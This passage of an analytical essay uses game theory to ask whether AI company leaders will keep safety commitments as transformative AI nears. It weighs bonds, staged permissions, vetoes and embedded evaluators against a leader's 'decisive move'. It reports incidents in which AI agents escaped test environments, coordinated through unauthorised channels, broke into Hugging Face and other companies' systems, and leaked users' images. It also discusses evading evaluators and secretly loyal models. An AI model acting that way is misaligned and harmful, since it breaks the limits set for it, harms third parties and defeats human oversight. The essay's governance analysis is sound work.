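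Amodei evidently expects a dangerous period soon, but he writes as if governments and courts will outlast it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed new laws and said that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But a leader who privately expected to escape the courts could publish the same essay, so it is better evidence of Amodei's views on AI than of how he expects to be held to account.

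OpenAI's leaders have publicly rejected the idea of a single winner in AI. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman warned in September about power concentrating in one person or company. On 30 November, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI wrote that it believed in a market where many companies can succeed, rather than a race with a "sole winner".

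OpenAI had expressed a similar expectation before. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes OpenAI's argument that its old capital structure, which capped investors' profits, did not make sense in "a world of many great AGI companies". If Altman believes that several companies will build AGI, he has less reason to think that any one of them will have a decisive move. But the belief also helped OpenAI argue for a change that investors wanted.

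### Promises that became weaker

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

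Amodei's essays defend the general reasoning behind a condition like this. He argues that if careful developers don't build the technology, authoritarian powers may get it instead, whereas a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Critics reply that such conditions make the promise nearly empty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's share sale, describes an earlier slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival slowed down too. The blogger had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would never slow down.

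Anthropic's February policy change fits a last-period effect, since a leader who expects to race at the end has a reason to withdraw a promise not to race. It fits an ordinary repeated game just as well, because a player who expects rivals to defect doesn't want to be the only one cooperating. Anthropic also changed the policy publicly instead of keeping the pledge and quietly ignoring it, which suggests it still cared about being caught breaking its word.

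Anthropic's conduct that spring was more cautious than the new policy might suggest. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company began withholding Mythos, one of its most valuable models, in about the same month that it abandoned the pledge to pause.

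OpenAI loosened a different restraint when it reorganised. Its original design put a nonprofit in charge of the business and capped investors' returns, so that most of the profit from AGI would go to the nonprofit. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* describes a plan under which the nonprofit's board could still fire the company's directors, but would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control. The directors' legal duty might also change from putting the mission first to balancing it against profit. We would expect such changes if leaders no longer wanted to keep rules written for the arrival of AGI as it came closer. But OpenAI also needed a great deal of capital, which may have been another reason for the plan. It also had to defend the plan to a state official who could object, so at least one party able to penalise it still mattered.

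Investors may have less power over Anthropic's leaders than over most executives. Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file an S-1, which describes its business and risks. After a close reading of Anthropic's, the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it. Shareholders who lose confidence in Amodei can sell their shares but would struggle to replace him. The arrangement also protects him from shareholders who want less caution, so whether it weakens restraint depends on what he wants to do.

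According to thezvi, Anthropic also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan in the S-1 and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they would give investors and the public different impressions. A company can keep a good reputation with several audiences by stressing different things to each, and this is easier if the audiences don't compare what they are told.

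### Disclosures, pauses and a shelved release

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports from an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. The admission was embarrassing, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face was already looking for the attacker. It had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

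Anthropic similarly disclosed that its model Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and accessed the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. If those companies had not noticed, Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, which would make its disclosure stronger evidence of restraint than OpenAI's. But Anthropic disclosed the incident after the Hugging Face attack, when staying silent about a similar incident would have looked much worse if discovered.

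A company's disclosures can't show what it has withheld. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, too, had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said this pause had "a real competitive cost". Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the September pause came straight after a series of security failures. The failures included unauthorised access to government websites and an agent that reached a public chatbot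 through a gap in its internet restrictions and leaked users' images. As of 1 December, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

Even a purely selfish leader might pause after failures like these, because another break-in could bring lawsuits or a government takeover. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's leaders responded to danger, but they don't show whether the leaders were worried about the public or the company.

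OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as damage control. The company had planned to release the model in October but decided against it after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. As far as is known, the model had not yet harmed anyone. Publicity is also a less likely motive, because the news came from a newspaper rather than a company announcement. Still, customers might not have wanted a less reliable product, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra.

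On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's most recent delay, which moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones.

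Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the S-1 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small sacrifice. It is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company, as one would expect from someone who will cooperate fully only if rivals do too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

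### Other reasons for the same conduct

A leader might hold back a model for many reasons, and each would lead to different conduct later.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | What to expect if it is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal risk from false statements to investors; new safety rules in California | Companies do what the rules require and little more |
| Customers and computing power | OpenAI ran short of capacity for its existing customers | Training speeds up again when capacity allows |
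| Share sale | Anthropic had filed a draft S-1 before Amodei's September essay | Caution fades after the sale |
| Staff and recruits | Resignations and public warnings from researchers | Caution fades if AI can replace the staff |
| Sincere concern | Anthropic's delay without an incident | Caution continues where nobody can see it |

Legal pressure on AI companies is real but limited. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy. He worries that a company could meet a legal reporting requirement without revealing much. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

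The shortage of computing power could explain some of OpenAI's interest in slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary safety pause with his staff while demand for Astra was straining capacity. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training would free chips for paying customers. But a shortage can't explain why OpenAI then shelved a finished model after poor safety results, unless running that model also took an unusual amount of computing power.

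The timing of Anthropic's share sale invites suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company had already submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 when Amodei called for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing. The shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait eleven days later, so Anthropic's caution continued after the listing, though the company still had a share price to protect. The price rise of about 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the announcement doesn't show that investors reward caution, because a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

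The effects of staff pressure are easier to trace. Alberto credits an Anthropic researcher's public resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream shortly before the essay. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. Both examples depend on companies needing people, a need that Sutskever and Brockman expected to matter less near AGI.

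Lawmakers, customers, investors and staff can all punish AI leaders for behaving badly. If that threat explains most of the restraint in 2026, the last-period effect has not yet removed leaders' reason to behave well. Anthropic's S-1 supports this reading. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that it also warns that a serious accident at any AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Although companies routinely list every risk they can think of, these two would hardly matter to a business whose dealings with the public were about to end. If the restraint does depend on the threat of punishment, it will last only while these groups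 can still punish leaders.

### Observations that would tell more

Conduct so far does not show what a leader would do with a decisive move available. In the earlier example, even an opportunistic leader who expected transformative AI in three years would keep most promises now, so a good record is weak evidence of character. Even proof of sincere concern would not show how a leader would act at that point, because one who refuses to break an ordinary promise may still give in to a much larger temptation.

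Restraint that hurt a company and that outsiders could not have seen would be better evidence of its leaders' motives than anything the companies have announced. Suppose a six-week delay would lose a company 2 units of value and the good publicity from it would gain 3. An opportunistic leader would order the delay and announce it. If the delay had to stay secret, the company would lose 2 units and gain nothing from publicity, so the opportunist would order it only to avoid some other harm to the company. Internal records that came out years later might reveal such cases, just as the 2017 emails revealed what OpenAI's founders thought in private. Leaders who have watched those emails appear in court may write more carefully now, so records of what they did would be more reliable than records of what they wrote.

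How a company acts after its circumstances change would also be informative. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge implies that it would be more willing to pause if it had a large lead. If it gained one and still declined to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, fear of rivals would no longer be a good excuse. Another test is whether leaders remain as cautious after they have sold most of their shares, or after AI has taken over work that their staff could refuse to do.

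Leaders could reveal more about their intentions by giving up power before they are able to make a decisive move. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they were willing to make themselves "easily firable". A leader who hopes to take control later loses far more by giving others the means to remove them than an honest leader does. But even a leader with that hope might agree if the arrangement would take effect only after AGI, when nobody might be able to enforce it. The offer is stronger evidence of honesty if the board can remove the leader immediately and the leader has no special class of shares with which to take that power back.

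## Restraints that do not rely on future dealings

Sutskever and Brockman's offer to make themselves easy to dismiss would have limited their power before they had a chance to misuse it. Other arrangements made in advance can restrain a leader who expects no further dealings. The leader might deposit money that they would lose by breaking an agreement, receive power in small amounts, or need other people's permission to use the company's strongest systems.

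### Money that a breach would forfeit

In the last year of dealings, the leader in the earlier example can earn 3 by being honest or 10 by committing a breach. Suppose the leader has deposited a bond of 8 with a trustee, who returns it after an honest year and keeps it after a breach. The leader then ends up with 3 + 8 = 11 by being honest, compared with 10 by committing a breach. A bond of 7 would make the two equal, so any larger bond deters the breach.

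The same bond can stop the three-permit game from unraveling. If any breach forfeits the bond and ends the permits, complying is worth 11 to the leader in year three, 14 in year two and 17 in year one, while a breach is worth 10 in any year. The regulator can safely grant every permit because the leader no longer gains by breaching in the last year.

A bond is easier to collect than a fine because the leader can't hide or spend money that a trustee already holds, but someone must still discover the breach. The trustee shouldn't profit from a forfeited bond, since that would give the trustee a reason to make false accusations.

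Few people could deposit a large bond when they start a job, but an employer can build one up by holding back part of their pay. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied how to stop law enforcement officials from taking bribes. They proposed paying officials well enough, and monitoring them closely enough, that honesty is the better choice, or giving them a share of the compensation that victims claim. An AI company could adapt the second method by giving part of a forfeited bond to an engineer who exposed the breach.

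Deferred pay also reduces the horizon problem, because an executive in the final year still has something to lose. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies similar reasoning to police officers with public pensions. It also describes state and municipal pension systems as badly underfunded. The threat of losing a pension is weaker if the officer doubts that the fund will pay it.

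### Why a price premium fails in the last year

Customers can discourage a seller from cheating by paying more than the product costs to make. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller who receives only the competitive price has no future profit to protect and always cheats. A higher price creates a stream of profit that the seller would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

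A leader who cheats also collects the premium once. Suppose customers pay the leader an extra 2 a year. Honesty then brings 5 a year and a breach brings 12, so the discount factor needed for honesty falls from 0.7 to about 0.58. With a two-year median forecast for transformative AI, δ is 0.67, so the premium makes honesty the better choice. But in a known last year, a breach still brings 7 more than honesty. A larger premium can't close that gap because the leader receives it either way, whereas the leader gets a bond back only by being honest.

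With a shorter horizon, a seller also needs a smaller increase in output to profit from cheating despite the premium. Klein and Leffler show that, at an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium will keep a seller honest unless cheating lets the seller increase output by more than 20 times the honest level. If we treat the chance of an end as extra interest, a median of two years until that end lowers this limit to about two times. A software company could expand that much far sooner than a factory.

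### When success cancels the forfeit

A bond works much less well against a decisive move. A leader who succeeds can take the money back from the trustee, so only a failed attempt forfeits it. In the earlier example, lasting honesty is worth 30, success 100 and failure −50. With a bond of B, an attempt with a chance p of success pays if

100p − (50 + B)(1 − p) > 30, that is, if p > (80 + B)/(150 + B).

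| Bond | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The bond of 7 that removes the gain from an ordinary breach therefore has almost no effect here. To deter a leader who is 80 percent sure of success, the bond would have to be twice the prize.

The leader may also expect money to matter less by the time the trustee returns the bond. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will make money worthless before then, each unit of the bond counts for half as much, and the bond needed to deter even an ordinary breach doubles to 14. If the leader is certain that money will be worthless, no bond is large enough. OpenAI's warning to investors about money after AGI suggests that such doubts are plausible.

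### Dividing one large step into small ones

Dividing a bargain into parts, as Schelling advised, reduces the temptation to cheat in each part. Suppose a regulator splits a year's permit into ten parts and checks the company's conduct after each one before granting the next. If the leader gets 0.3 from honesty in one part and 1 from a breach, cheating in the last part gains only 0.7. Under strict backward induction, the leader would still cheat from the start because 0.7 is still a gain, but a bond of slightly more than 0.7 would prevent this.

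Small steps also let partners learn about each other before much is at stake. The economist Joel Watson studied partnerships that start small for this reason, and Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment supports the idea when the stakes increase modestly.

Power over AI may not grow in even steps. Suppose that each time partners allow a company more chips and more autonomous systems, the leader's chance of seizing power rises by 0.1. If the leader needs a chance of at least 0.53 to make an attempt, partners can allow five steps and must refuse the sixth. But if the fifth step raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.9, they will have allowed too much before they see any warning. They also need to see each step when it happens, and a company that improves its models in secret may take several at once.

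### Permission before the move

A veto can prevent a decisive move even if the leader wants to make it. Suppose a leader acting alone has a 0.9 chance of success, but the company's security system requires other people to approve any use of its strongest models for hacking or weapons design. Each approver has a 0.25 chance of refusing, and any refusal means failure. One approver lowers the leader's chance of success to about 0.68. A second approver who decides independently lowers it to about 0.51, which is less than the 0.53 the leader needs. If the second approver always agrees with the first, the chance stays at about 0.68.

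*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson and his co-authors, recommends that companies build security strong enough to stop their own senior executives and share access to advanced systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that governments ensure no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But a leader can't single-handedly remove government oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces.

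According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. Its powers are part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so they are harder to withdraw than an ordinary company promise.

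The committee may be less independent than its powers suggest. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI also hasn't published the full scope of the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a leader from using an unreleased model inside the company.

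### Outside evaluators inside the companies

People who hold a veto need to know what they are approving. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

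Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that Anthropic had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

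Even under these terms, redactions can remove a great deal. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and an official deciding whether to stop a project would need to see more than METR could publish.

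Evaluators may also have reasons to please the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The prospect of future business with Anthropic could discourage Accenture from publishing an unwelcome finding. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

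On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. Apollo can at least report when redactions have affected its conclusions.

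Evaluators could also reduce the time a leader has for secret preparations. In the earlier example, if they raised the monthly chance of discovery from 5 to 10 percent, the leader would have five months instead of twelve. But if the evaluators left after four months, the leader could wait until they were gone to begin.

OpenAI's evaluators are also looking mainly for a danger other than secret loyalty to the chief executive. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a secretly loyal model might be doing what its developer intended. To find such loyalty, Davidson and his co-authors recommend examining the training data and code as well as the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to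 know whether results apply outside the settings that researchers test.

### Which commitments anyone can enforce

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page, voluntary agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, and hire outside auditors. An independent committee of each company's board would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

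The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that ignored these dates would mainly risk its reputation, so they would do little to restrain a leader who has stopped caring about reputation.

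Existing law can add penalties. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, doesn't start until 2028, so a leader who expected to make a decisive move in 2027 would have little reason to worry about it.

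| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Can a public authority enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Anthropic | Six METR employees have access | No, but METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI's outside assessments | Four agreements for limited work | No, though some assessors can disclose what OpenAI withheld |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December | No |
| Powers of OpenAI's safety committee | The committee has requested two delays | Probably, through two state attorneys general |
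| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Yes, from 2028 |

### What each restraint needs to survive

These restraints differ in who must still be able to act, and when.

| Restraint | What it needs | When | Effect on a decisive move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price premium | Customers who will buy again | After a breach | None if the move succeeds |
| Bond or deferred pay | An independent trustee or court, and a use for money | After a breach | Deters only through the risk of failure |
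| Small steps | A partner who can refuse the next step | Between steps | Can prevent it if no single step is decisive |
| Evaluators and audits | Someone who can act on the findings | Before the move | Can prevent it if they discover the plan in time |
| Veto | Someone whose consent the leader needs | Before the move | Can prevent it if the leader can't replace or bypass that person |

A veto can work even if nobody could punish the leader afterwards, but someone has to establish it before the leader is strong enough to refuse. Davidson et al. argue that even powerful leaders have good reason to support such safeguards while they don't know who will end up in control. Suppose three leaders each have an equal chance of seizing power, and that winning is worth 100 and living under a rival's rule is worth −50. Each leader expects (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0, compared with 30 from lasting honesty,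 so all three would accept a veto that bound them equally. A leader who already had a 0.6 chance of winning would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, and would refuse.
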